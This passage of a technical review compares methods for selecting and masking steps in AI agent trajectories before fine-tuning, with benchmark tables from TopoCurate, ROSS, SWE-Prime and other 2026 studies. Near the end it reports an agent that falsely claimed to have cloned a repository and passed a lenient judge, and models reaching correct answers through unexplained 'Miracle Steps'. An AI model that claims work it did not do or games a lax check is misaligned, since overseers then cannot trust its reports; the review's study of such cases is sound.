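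Comparing all successful runs with all failed ones would mix the effect of the path with the ability of the model and the difficulty of the task. Lee therefore looked for cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task:

| Result of three runs | Model and task pairs |
|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 |
| Mixed | 515 |
| All failed | 1,485 |

Lee built each canonical set without runs from the tested model's family, so that a model's runs would not be compared with its own typical behavior. This left too few successful runs in 27 of the 515 mixed cases, so the main analysis covers the other 488. On average, successful runs had an overlap with the canonical set 0.060 higher than failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

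The difference is real but modest. Lee estimates that an increase of 0.060 in overlap goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The successful runs had the higher overlap in only about 60% of the mixed cases, so a developer who picked out the successful run by overlap alone would often be wrong.

### Does leaving the common path cause failure?

Lee argues that it does. Within each mixed case, the model and task stay the same, so only the randomness in the model's choices should differ between runs. Lee treats this as a natural experiment in which chance assigns some runs to the usual path and moves others off it.

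The gap takes a long time to appear:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in overlap |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

These figures come from a slightly smaller set of 454 cases. The first three are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee concludes that failed runs usually drift off course gradually rather than take one wrong turn at the start. As further evidence, after an agent calls a tool outside the canonical set, its next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

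However, the timing also suggests that failure could cause the drift. Randomness in the model's choices can also lead an agent to misread a number or enter the wrong argument. An agent that makes such a mistake halfway through may spend the rest of the run trying other tools to find out what went wrong, and its overlap would then fall because of the mistake. The consecutive calls outside the canonical set also have an ordinary explanation, since agents often use one tool several times in a row, for example to read a series of web pages.

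The overlap also partly measures whether a run finished. In the software-project task, two of the three canonical tools write the result and declare the task complete, so a run that gets stuck before then will lack both, whatever stopped it. This would produce a gap that grows sharply at the end, as Lee's does. Lee acknowledges that some other difference between the runs could cause both higher overlap and success, and proposes testing this by copying a run at the 75% point, steering one copy back towards the canonical tools, and leaving the other alone.

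Lee proposes a monitor that would check each run's overlap once the run was 75% complete and restart the third with the lowest overlap. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this figure without running a trial, and it assumes that a restarted run would have the overlap of a typical successful run and that the higher overlap would make it succeed. The monitor would also need some way to tell when a run was 75% complete.

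The paper doesn't test overlap as a way to choose training data, so using it for that is an inference. Lee compares successes with failures, whereas a developer filtering successful runs needs to tell repeatable successes from lucky ones. The closest evidence is a comparison of two groups of successful runs. Overlap averaged 0.665 when a model succeeded in all three runs, and 0.644 among the successful runs when a model had a mixed record. The difference is in the right direction, but it would be a weak basis for discarding a run because it is only 0.021 and the two groups involve different models and tasks.

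### Estimating the chance of success from each state

*TopoCurate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares runs in finer detail and uses the result to choose trajectories for SFT. It first merges equivalent turns, each consisting of the agent's reasoning, its action and the environment's response. Two turns count as the same state if both their actions and their responses are very similar. To measure similarity, it uses an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning.

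Including the response lets the method separate states in which the agent took the same action but now faces different situations. For example, a request to change an order might succeed in one run and return "user confirmation required" in another. In a test with 16 runs per task, merging reduced an average of 392 to 526 turns per task to between 87 and 138 states, depending on the type of task.

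The merged states form a graph, and each state $v$ gets an estimated chance of success:

$$\Phi(v) = \frac{\text{successful runs that pass through } v}{\text{all runs that pass through } v}$$

If eight runs reach a state and six of them go on to succeed, then $\Phi(v) = 0.75$. Merging makes this estimate possible, because without it almost every state would appear in only one run and have a value of 0 or 1. The graph also needs to include failed runs, since with only successes every state would have a value of 1. Yang and colleagues describe building the graph after an outcome filter, so it is unclear how they included the failures when choosing data for SFT.

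They then score each successful run in three ways:

1. Recovery rewards a run that enters a state with a low chance of success and gets out again. If the chance drops to 0.3 and returns to 0.9 two turns later, the run earns $(0.9 - 0.3)/2 = 0.3$. A quicker recovery earns more, and a run with no such drop earns nothing.
2. Efficiency compares the run with the shortest known route between two states. A run that takes six turns where another run needed three gets $3/6 = 0.5$. The score uses the least efficient stretch of the run.
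3. Diversity rewards states that few runs visit but that often lead to success. The score is the average of $\text{Acc}(v)/\log(1+P(v))$ over the states in the run, where $\text{Acc}(v)$ is the local success rate and $P(v)$ measures how popular the state is.

The method standardizes the scores and combines them, weighting efficiency at 0.4 and each of the others at 0.3. It keeps the trajectories with the highest totals.

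Yang and colleagues reward recovery because a student will make mistakes its teacher didn't, and a student trained only on flawless runs has no examples of how to recover. They also say that outcome filters treat careful and fragile runs alike, such as when one agent checks the rules before acting and another succeeds without checking. But their recovery score doesn't directly reward the careful agent, which may never enter a bad state to recover from.

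### What the graph added to an outcome filter

The candidate data were about 3,000 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks. TopoCurate reduced these to about 2,400. Yang and colleagues used the data to fine-tune two Qwen3 models and tested them on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running each test eight times. The table gives the average success rate.

| Student and filter | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
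|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, outcome filter | 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.451 |
| 8B, TopoCurate | 0.445 | 0.529 | 0.435 | 0.470 |
| 32B, outcome filter | 0.483 | 0.591 | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| 32B, TopoCurate | 0.526 | 0.623 | 0.539 | 0.563 |

The smaller model gained 1.9 points on average and the larger one 3.1. On a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the larger model improved in all four categories, by 1 to 5 points. The smaller model improved in two, stayed the same in one and got worse in one. So the graph seems to have helped, although the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

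A comparison with equal amounts of data gives better evidence. The 8B model trained on 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, selected either by outcome alone or by TopoCurate:

| Share of data used | Outcome filter | TopoCurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.312 | 0.389 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.421 |
| 20% | 0.405 | 0.448 |

With a fifth of the data, TopoCurate came close to the 0.451 that the student reached with the ordinary outcome filter. The advantage was largest in the smallest dataset, where each example matters most. This could be because the selected runs were more reliable or because they were more varied.

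Yang and colleagues drew the SFT data from tasks that an untrained Qwen3-32B already solved at least 70% of the time, then had a stronger model produce the trajectories. Lucky successes were therefore probably rare in this data, so the experiment is mainly about choosing among good runs.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one score at a time, raise further doubts about why the method works:

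| Scores used to choose data for the 8B model | Average |
|---|---|
| None (outcome filter only) | 0.451 |
| Diversity and efficiency | 0.456 |
| Recovery and efficiency | 0.431 |
| Recovery and diversity | 0.435 |
| All three | 0.470 |

Two of the three partial versions did worse than using no graph, by 1.6 and 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the three aims need to balance each other. They may be right, since a preference for recovery could fill the data with long, error-prone runs unless another score offsets it. But the losses are about as large as the method's entire gain of 1.9 points, so if chance could explain them, it could also explain much of the gain.

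The weights matter too. When the researchers weighted efficiency at 0.3 and the other two scores at 0.4, the average fell to 0.452, almost the same as the outcome filter's. This suggests that a developer would need to tune the weights, although the paper describes the method as robust to changes in them.

Both weak versions in the ablation used the recovery score, and *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why. It put runs by five models on shared graphs and marked regions where outcomes were particularly good or bad. On τ²-bench, successful runs entered bad regions about 40 percentage points less often than failed runs. On SWE-bench, successful runs stood out for recovering, and were about 11 points more likely than failed ones to move from a bad region to a good one. In customer service, an agent may be unable to undo a wrong change to a booking, whereas a coding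 agent can usually edit the file again.

Yang and colleagues trained and tested on customer-service tasks, where avoiding trouble seems to matter more than escaping it, so their recovery score might be more useful for coding agents. The evidence from Nian and colleagues is only suggestive, because they used the outcomes of the runs to define the bad regions, so successes and failures were bound to differ somewhat. Annotators judged that 36% of the 50 regions they examined contained exploration. A drop in the estimated chance of success may therefore mean only that the agent stopped to gather information, and the recovery score could reward that as if the agent had corrected an error.

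TopoCurate's results also don't show whether its students became more repeatable. Besides average success rates, Yang and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, as a sign that a model has learned varied solutions. In telecom, the larger student's pass@8 was 0.89 with TopoCurate and 0.88 without it. A student could score that high while solving most tasks only occasionally. Yang and colleagues ran each task eight times, so they could have calculated pass^8, which requires all eight runs to succeed, but they don't report it.

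The method is at least quick to try. In a test on one set of tasks, building the graph took 33 to 40 minutes per task type, compared with roughly four to five hours for ordinary outcome filtering. Developers who already sample many runs per task could add the comparison with little extra time.

### Should a filter prefer common paths or rare ones?

The methods score an unusual success differently. A filter based on Lee's canonical set would score it lower for using different tools. *AgentLens* gives it a lower reference-match score, though it can still rate an orderly run as solid. TopoCurate scores it higher for diversity.

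The argument for using common paths is that independent runs rarely make the same error, so steps that recur across many successes are more likely to be useful. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reasoning without tools. Its method samples five solutions to a problem, removes steps that look unlike the others, and writes a new solution from the remaining steps. With GPT-5.4-nano, it raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 44.1% to 63.2%.

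Comparing solutions probably accounts for only a small part of that gain. In a separate ablation, using one sampled solution instead of five only lowered accuracy on the same benchmark from 60.6% to 58.1%. Ling and colleagues also warn that when many solutions share faulty reasoning, looking for consensus can reinforce the error.

The two-path example shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose the agent takes the sound path only 15% of the time and guesses otherwise, with the same success rates as before (0.9 and 0.2). Out of 100 runs, about 14 successes come from the sound path and 17 from guesses. Most successful runs are then guesses, so a majority rule would treat guessing as the standard method and mark down the sound runs.

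Majority rules can also reject good alternatives. A task might have two sound routes, one through web search and one through a database, each using two tools of its own and a shared tool to submit the answer. If 60% of successes use web search, the canonical set contains only the three tools on that route. A run that takes the database route shares just one of the five tools used across both routes, so its overlap is 0.2, however reliable the route is. Such tasks may be fairly common, since Lee found strong agreement about tools among the successful runs of only 58% of tasks.

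Yang and colleagues have a good reason to preserve rare paths. If 80% of the training data follows one route, a student may not learn the alternatives well enough to use them when a new task requires one. But their diversity score doesn't distinguish a good alternative from a lucky guess that only one run tried. If that run succeeded, the local success rate is $1/1 = 100\%$. If popularity is the number of runs that visit a state, a state visited only by that run scores $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$. A state that led to success in 11 of 12 runs scores $(11/12)/\ln 13 \approx 0.36$. The single success therefore scores about four times as high, although there is far less evidence for it.

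To find repeatable paths, a filter should use each path's pass rate instead of rewarding or penalizing its popularity among successes. A developer can calculate the pass rate only by keeping the failed runs. In the example with 100 runs, about 14 of the 15 runs on the sound path succeed, compared with 17 of the 85 guesses, so the sound path is clearly better even though it supplies fewer successes. TopoCurate already estimates the pass rate for each state. A developer could use these estimates to choose between paths, and require a minimum number of visits before trusting them.

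With 16 runs per task, however, only two or three would follow the sound path in this example. Two successes in two runs give a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 16%, which is below the success rate of the guess. The developer can use the comparison to identify the path as promising, but would then have to test it, for example by giving new runs a written plan.

Even a well-tested path may combine sound and unsound runs if the comparison treats them as the same. The shop-order run that selects March and the one that averages the whole year have the same stages and tools, nearly identical commands, and similar lists of averages as output, so a method based on text similarity could merge them into one state. To separate them, a comparison has to represent the condition that selects March, and general-purpose similarity measures may miss such a small difference.

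## Can the accidental parts of a successful run be left out of training?

A developer can keep a successful run but train the student on only some of its steps. Mistakes and detours stay in the student's context, but it isn't trained to copy them. This works best when the rest of the run didn't depend on the accident. If the run succeeded because of a lucky guess, the remaining steps still depend on that guess even when it is left out of training.

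### Train on a mistake, mask it or delete it?

Suppose an agent working on the shop orders takes a wrong turn and then recovers:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints the first rows | The column names |
| 2 | Averages all rows by region and saves the result to a file | West leads |
| 3 | Notices that this covered the whole year, selects March and replaces the file | South leads |
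| 4 | Answers "South" | (none) |

Loss masking gives each turn $t$ a weight $w_t$ of 1 or 0. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the agent wrote in that turn, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \sum_{i \in A_t} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})}{\sum_t w_t\,|A_t|}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary SFT loss. Setting $w_2 = 0$ removes step 2 from the sum, but its tokens remain in $x_{<i}$, so the model still conditions on them when it predicts steps 3 and 4.

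| Treatment of step 2 | What the student learns |
|---|---|
| Train on it | To average the whole year first and correct it afterwards |
| Mask it | To notice and correct the mistake when it appears |
| Delete it | To correct a mistake that isn't in its context |

After deletion, the agent in step 3 refers to an average it never calculated and replaces a file it never created, so the student could learn to talk about work it hasn't done. Cutting the run off at step 2 would avoid this but lose the recovery and the answer. A companion article to JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, one of the main papers on masking, favors masking for these reasons. Masking keeps the record of the run intact and lets the student learn the recovery, which TopoCurate's recovery score is also meant to encourage.

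Masking removes a bad example but doesn't supply a good one, so the student has to learn from other runs to select March straight after step 1. Masking also can't repair a run whose success depended on the accident. If an agent treats a missing value as "no" and happens to be right, masking the guess still leaves an answer based on it. The developer would have to mask the answer too, which would leave little to learn from.

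### Choosing which steps to mask

The simplest rule masks any step that caused a tool error. *SWE-Lego*, a training recipe for coding agents, combines this rule with a curriculum based on difficulty and reports that the two together improved actions and raised scores. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) tested the rule on its own with two students, two teachers and two benchmarks. Masking gained between 0.0 and 1.0 points over training on the same successful runs unmasked. Tool errors are a poor sign of mistakes, because a sensible check for a missing file may return an error, while a real mistake such as averaging the wrong months does not.

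Most projects therefore ask a language model to judge the steps. Xue, Peng and colleagues (*EvoCUA*, 2026) trained agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and used a judge to mask redundant steps in successful runs. They report that without such filtering, agents clicked the same spot endlessly or chose conflicting actions for the same screen. Rejection sampling fine-tuning as a whole raised their 32-billion-parameter model's OSWorld score by 3.13 points, but they don't report the mask's effect separately.

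For impossible tasks, Xue and colleagues remove all the intermediate actions and keep only the reasoning and a final action that declares failure, which is closer to deletion. If the attempts are also removed from the context, the student could learn to give up without trying.

A judge that looks for waste may remove useful exploration. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Iris*, a project on web-search agents, warn that a turn which looks wasteful by itself is often a reasonable exploratory step. They tried to limit the damage in two ways:

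1. They asked the judge to criticize a sample of runs freely, then turned the failures that kept recurring into explicit criteria. The judge applied these criteria to each turn, with the question, the reference answer and the neighbouring turns in view.
2. They masked at most 10% of the agent's turns in any run.

The cap limits how much a bad judge can remove, but it leaves some errors in a run that contains many. The *Iris* agents scored well on search benchmarks, but their training also included RL and other filtering, and no experiment isolates the mask's effect.

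### Masking single tokens

A turn can contain a sound plan and one wrong claim, so masking the whole turn also removes the plan from training. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) masks individual tokens instead. It uses successful attempts that a model produced during earlier RL or distillation for a further round of SFT.

For agent runs, one judge looks for errors, and a second finds the smallest piece of text that contains each error and marks correct text nearby as protected. The judges have no quota of errors to find, and a run stays out of the data if they can't settle where an error begins and ends. A reasonable test that fails remains a training target, and an error still counts even if success follows.

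The judges also distinguish errors from omissions. If the agent skipped a necessary step, there is no text to mask, and the instructions forbid masking correct text next to the gap instead. This matters because the fault in a lucky success is often an omission. For example, the run that never selects March may contain a correct command for averaging by region, and masking cannot add the missing condition.

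*ROSS* tests masking directly, although on single answers without tools. It compares SFT on the same examples with and without the mask. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and instruction following, the model averaged 58.40% before this training, 58.49% after training without the mask, and 62.20% after training with it. In separate experiments on mathematics and programming alone, the mask added 0.4 to 1.9 points.

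Some of the gain in the six-benchmark test may come from a change in the balance of the training data, not only from removing bad text. Masking parts of the mathematics and programming answers gives the other examples a larger share of the loss. The largest improvement from masking, 5.3 points, was in instruction following, where the training examples had no masks.

The result for agents is promising but less specific to masking. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 64.2% before the extra training, 65.2% after SFT on all its successful runs, and 68.4% with *ROSS*. *ROSS* discards some runs and masks parts of others, so we can't tell how much the masking contributed. After SFT on mathematics, however, the model trained on every successful answer without masking did better than the *ROSS* model on all three benchmarks outside mathematics.

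### Rescuing failed runs with a critic

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, use masking mainly to recover useful steps from failed runs. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed coding runs from SWE-smith. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Their method trains on every step of the successful runs, and on every step of the failed runs except the harmful ones.

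The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table gives its average score over seven repeats on SWE-bench Verified, with the standard deviation.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Successful runs | 30.9% ± 1.1 |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% ± 1.7 |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% ± 0.9 |
| Successful and failed runs, both with harmful steps masked | 29.4% ± 1.6 |

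Adding the failed runs unmasked made the student worse, but adding them with masking improved it by 1.3 points over successful runs alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). However, the seven repeats appear to be evaluations of a single trained model, and two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Firmer support comes from a comparison that used several training runs on failed attempts alone, in which masking added 1.1 points (interval 0.4 to 1.8).

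Also masking the harmful steps in successful runs lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4% (last row of the table), although the critic had labelled only 4.1% of the steps in those runs harmful.

The critic's accuracy may help explain this. Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps from 20 runs by hand, and the critic agreed with them on 58.6%. The reported error rates imply that about 57% of the steps were good, so a critic that called every step good would have done almost as well. The critic found about 30 of the roughly 106 harmful steps and flagged about 20 steps that were not harmful.

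The critic flagged about 6% of the steps that weren't harmful. That is more than the 4.1% of all steps it flagged in the successful runs, so many of the steps it masked there may have been sound. Still, losing 4% of the steps at random should hardly matter when thousands of similar steps remain. Either the critic kept removing the same useful kind of step, or the drop is partly due to chance in training.

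Judging by its instructions, the critic might wrongly remove reasonable exploration. It is supposed to work out the shortest correct path and compare each step with that path. Opening an irrelevant file counts as harmful, as does an edit in the wrong place, even though opening a file is often the only way to find out whether it is relevant.

According to JetBrains Research, a lenient critic leaves harmful steps in the training data, while a strict one removes useful steps. Developers can adjust the strictness by changing the critic's instructions or by setting a threshold on its confidence score, but they need to tune this for each dataset. Slinko and colleagues didn't measure how strictness affects the results.

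### Selecting whole runs and then segments

Long successful runs can contain many accidental steps. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, 7.6% of one teacher's successful coding runs and 9.3% of another's passed the tests but used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally. Some of these agents may have made a correct change early and failed to stop, so the early steps would still be worth learning.

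Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, deal with such runs in two stages. They began with 32,161 successful coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B and scored each one on five things, with equal weight:

1. Whether the agent looked at the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last.
2. How often its tool calls succeeded, compared with other runs.
3. Whether it avoided making the same call twice in a row.
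4. Whether it avoided finding the answer in the project's version history.
5. How closely the size of its change matched the developers' own fix.

The last score multiplies two ratios. If the developers changed one file and 10 lines, and the agent changed two files and 30 lines, the score is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$. A change no larger than the developers' gets the full score of 1. Zheng and colleagues then grouped similar issues and took the best runs from each group, keeping 10% of all runs.

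In the second stage, a language model divides each remaining run into segments, such as a series of steps that trace where the code uses a function. It scores each segment from 0 to 10 on whether it contributed to the fix, whether the student model could learn from it, and whether it contained risky behaviour. The student model is given the whole run but trains only on segments that score at least 7.

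The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each of three students resolved, followed by their scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks in several programming languages.

| Training data | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 / 8.2 | 40.4 / 11.2 | 44.8 / 29.6 |
| All successful runs | 36.8 / 16.8 | 41.4 / 24.6 | 51.0 / 31.1 |
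| Random 10% | 26.6 / 9.2 | 39.6 / 10.8 | 41.2 / 27.2 |
| Selected 10%, unmasked | 34.6 / 17.1 | 43.6 / 23.0 | 50.2 / 30.9 |
| Selected 10%, masked | 39.6 / 18.9 | 51.4 / 27.0 | 53.2 / 34.8 |

Selecting whole runs did much better than choosing the same number at random, but it beat training on all the successful runs in only two of the six comparisons. Masking then raised every score by 1.8 to 7.8 points. The last two rows use the same runs, so comparing them gives the best evidence that masking parts of successful agent runs can help.

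The method was also sensitive to strictness in this experiment. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, the student scored 46.8% at a threshold of 5, 53.2% at 7, 49.6% at 8 and 47.0% at 9. Only the threshold of 7 did better than using no mask, which scored 50.2%.

The low score at a threshold of 5 is odd, because that mask removes the least and should give a result close to 50.2%. Chance may therefore move these scores by several points, and the threshold of 7 was chosen as the best of several tried on a benchmark that also appears in the main results. But a threshold of 7 also improved all five other combinations of student and benchmark, which were not used to choose it.

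Masking successful runs helped in *SWE-Prime* but hurt in the experiment by Slinko and colleagues, possibly because *SWE-Prime* used a better judge. Its judge could consult the developers' fix and assessed whole segments, whereas the critic in the other experiment labelled single steps against a hypothetical path it had generated. But the projects also used different student models and different runs, and *SWE-Prime* had already removed the untidiest runs. Neither paper tests whether the judge explains the difference in results.

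### Training only on decisions the agent could justify

A judge's opinion about whether a step was useful can be hard to verify. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test of whether the agent had the information it needed at the time of each decision. This test targets guesses, which are decisions that nothing in the preceding text supports.

For a tool call to become a training target, it has to run without an error, and any identifiers in it must have appeared earlier in something the agent could see. The whole run must also succeed and complete the required operations in the right order. In simplified notation, the weight on turn $t$ is

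$$w_t = R \cdot Q \cdot e_t \cdot v_t$$

where $R$ is 1 if the run succeeded, $Q$ is 1 if the required operations occurred in order, $e_t$ is 1 if the call ran properly, and $v_t$ is 1 if visible information supported it. A single zero masks the turn.

One of their examples is a customer-service agent that looks up an account by email and gets the reply "user not found". The agent asks for the customer's name and ZIP code, finds the account that way and continues. The student trains on the decisions that follow the error, but not on the failed lookup. The lookup and the error stay in the context, where they explain why the agent asked for more details.

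Such examples are rare unless a developer creates them deliberately. In a pool of 34,772 candidate runs, only 10.0% contained an approved decision after a real error. Hu and colleagues therefore generate new tasks that require sequences missing from the data, including recoveries. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes and tested them on τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL, a benchmark of software calls. Average scores rose by 16.9 to 29.8 points compared with the same models before this training, so the gains reflect the whole method, including the new tasks.

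A matched test on the 8-billion-parameter model better isolates the effect of the masking rule. Looser targets from successful runs gave an average of 65.22%, and requiring visible support raised it to 67.97%. Scores on all three benchmarks rose by 2.5 to 3 points. But each version had only one training run, and one task in the smallest test set can change the overall average by 0.56 points, so Hu and colleagues treat gains of this size as indicating only the direction of the effect.

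Changing the weighting made a much larger difference. One run can produce several training examples, which normally gives long interactions more influence. Giving each run equal total weight raised the average from 59.94% to 67.97%, with the same runs and masks. A developer comparing masks should therefore check that the masks don't also change how much each run counts.

*From Patches to Trajectories* found a larger benefit from a similar check. Its method uses the developers' fix to steer a teacher towards useful discoveries, and sometimes replaces one of the teacher's steps. A replacement may mention only files and functions that the agent has already seen, and its reasoning must follow from what the agent has observed. Without this check, the larger student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. Steps written with knowledge of the fix probably contain far more unjustified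 leaps than ordinary runs, so the check may matter less for ordinary data.

An agent can also follow an unsound method even when every value it uses has visible support. The rule would catch an agent that invented an order number and happened to match a real one. It could still approve an agent that books a table for eight o'clock without checking availability, because the time and the restaurant both come from the user's request. To catch that mistake, the developer would have to list the availability check among the required operations.

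### What if the critic is wrong?

Among the projects that use a model to choose what to mask, only Slinko and colleagues report how often the model was right, and their critic did poorly. Zheng and colleagues, *EvoCUA*, *Iris* and *ROSS* give no accuracy figures for their judges. The improved scores are indirect evidence that some of these judges are useful, but they don't show which steps a judge got wrong.

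A critic may share the teacher's errors. If both models include cancelled orders in "average order value", the critic will approve a step that does so. *ROSS* has a second judge review the text selected from single answers, but GLM-5.2 appears to do both jobs, so the second review may repeat the first judge's error. A reference answer gives the judge some independent evidence, which is one advantage of the approach in *Iris* and *SWE-Prime*.

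But knowing the answer can also lead a judge to undervalue exploration. A programmer who has seen the fix knows which file contains the bug, so reading two other files looks like a waste of time, but for an agent that hasn't seen the fix, reading them may be the right way to narrow the search. In one successful run, JetBrains Research labels opening an unrelated file as unnecessary. Its method doesn't mask unnecessary steps, but the judge in *EvoCUA* masks redundant ones, so a similar label there would remove the step from training.

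Leaving out accidental steps could remove the ones that make a method repeatable. Suppose an agent checks which tables are free, finds one at eight o'clock and books it. The same booking would have succeeded without the check, so a judge that looks only for steps that contributed to the result could mask the check. The student would then train on the booking, which a lucky agent could also have made, but not on the check. *ROSS* guards against this in single answers by instructing the judge to keep correct verification, and *SWE-Prime* counts verification as a contribution to the fix.

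A developer could test a judge by comparing the results of masking the steps it picks with the results of masking the same number of steps at random. This would show whether the judge's choices matter or whether training on fewer steps has an effect by itself. Neither Slinko and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report this comparison. A developer could also save the environment's state before a supposedly redundant step and compare runs that take the step with runs that skip it. For the restaurant agent, this second test would have to include busy evenings.

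## What if a wrong method succeeds every time?

Most of the filters described so far look for successes that an agent could repeat, but an agent can repeat a mistake too. A method is repeatable if it usually succeeds at the same task, and sound if it succeeds for a reason that carries over to similar tasks. Either property can occur without the other:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Selects the March orders and averages them by region | Averages the whole year, which gives the right answer because South led both in March and overall |
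| Not repeatable | Checks which tables are free before booking, but the booking site often times out | Guesses a missing value instead of looking it up, and guesses differently next time |

Rerunning the task or applying a self-consistency filter can expose the guess but does not remove the yearly average. Either check may also discard the careful booking.

Repetition can even favor the wrong method. Suppose an agent correctly averages only March in half of its attempts and wrongly averages the whole year in the other half. Selecting March takes an extra step that sometimes fails, so the correct method succeeds 90% of the time, while averaging the whole year always gives the expected answer. If the developer keeps only the successful runs, 53% of them use the wrong method. If the developer then repeats each remaining run's path three more times and keeps only those that succeed every time,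 the share rises to 60%.

An unsound method can keep succeeding because every attempt relies on the same misconception, because the model memorized the answer during its original training, or because the check misses the flaw.

### More verdicts from the same check

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that collecting more verdicts from a faulty check can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. For an answer $y$ to a task $x$, let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the check accepts it and $c(x,y)$ be 1 if it is correct. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer, so $c(x,y) \le R(x,y)$ and the only possible error is accepting a wrong one.

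Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the check gives the same verdicts in both. Any record of tasks, attempts and verdicts is then equally likely in both cases, so a rule based only on that record will raise false alarms in the first case as often as it raises correct ones in the second. Even if the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no such rule is guaranteed to find them.

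The paper is about RL, but its argument applies equally when a developer calculates pass rates before SFT. The result is worst-case because it covers only rules that use no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who reads the agent's command and notices that it never selects March has that knowledge. Moya and colleagues get it from audits that check whether an accepted answer is correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

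### Six kinds of correct answer from flawed reasoning

In mathematics problems, these errors can take many forms. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small Qwen3 model trained with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. An automated step proposed recurring flaws in the model's solutions that reached the correct answer on problems from four benchmarks, and four annotators reviewed these solutions by hand. They set aside five problems, mostly because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

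| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a rule for 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every number | 21 |
| Miracle Step | After confused working, writes the correct value without deriving it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs | 18 |
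| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Repeating the problem would never expose some of these flaws. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, every time, but the same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, which is wrong. Other flaws do less harm. An irrelevant error may be a small slip in a good solution, and testing a few cases is a reasonable way to find a rule, though it doesn't prove one.

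To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. In one of the benchmarks, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses in that range would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with the other flaws.

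The model could evidently reach many answers without its written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think it had memorized some of them during its original training, though they describe the link as a correlation. A memorized answer is likely to recur across attempts, so it would pass both a repetition test and an agreement test.

They also collected 32 questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. A filter that chooses among the correct answers to such a question has no soundly reasoned one to choose. Stronger models of the time did better on these questions, but the reasoning was still flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

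### Lenient judges and search shortcuts

Agents can pass a flawed check without solving the task. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee et al., 2026) improves agents by rewriting their instructions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one experiment, the rewritten instructions told the agent to perform "a plausible generic action" when a task didn't specify its target. Asked to clone a code repository (copy it to another machine), the agent only retrieved the command for doing so, then claimed to have cloned it. The evaluator, a language model, accepted this because the agent had no terminal in which to run the command. If the evaluator were always this lenient, the same false claim would succeed every time.

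The full method uses a second model, the Curator, to choose a past success as a trusted example. The Curator's instructions require the behavior to be genuinely correct and supported by at least one other independent success. The additional success helps rule out luck, but only the correctness requirement would exclude the false claim about the repository.

Yu and colleagues compared this choice with using the most recent success. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the success rate was 46.8% with the Curator's choice and 42.4% with the most recent success. On a set of website tasks, the difference was 0.6 points, well within the variation between evaluations. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two requirements, and because it concerns instructions, it can't show whether such a rule improves SFT data.

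*Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related check to fine-tuning data. Its dataset, InfoSeek, has more than 50,000 questions that should each require several linked searches. One question describes a small bird that has three subspecies and was named by a man who once worked for his father and whose wife was an artist. The agent is meant to identify the man, John Gould, and then find the bird. It might instead recognize the bird from its size and subspecies, and learn nothing about linking searches.

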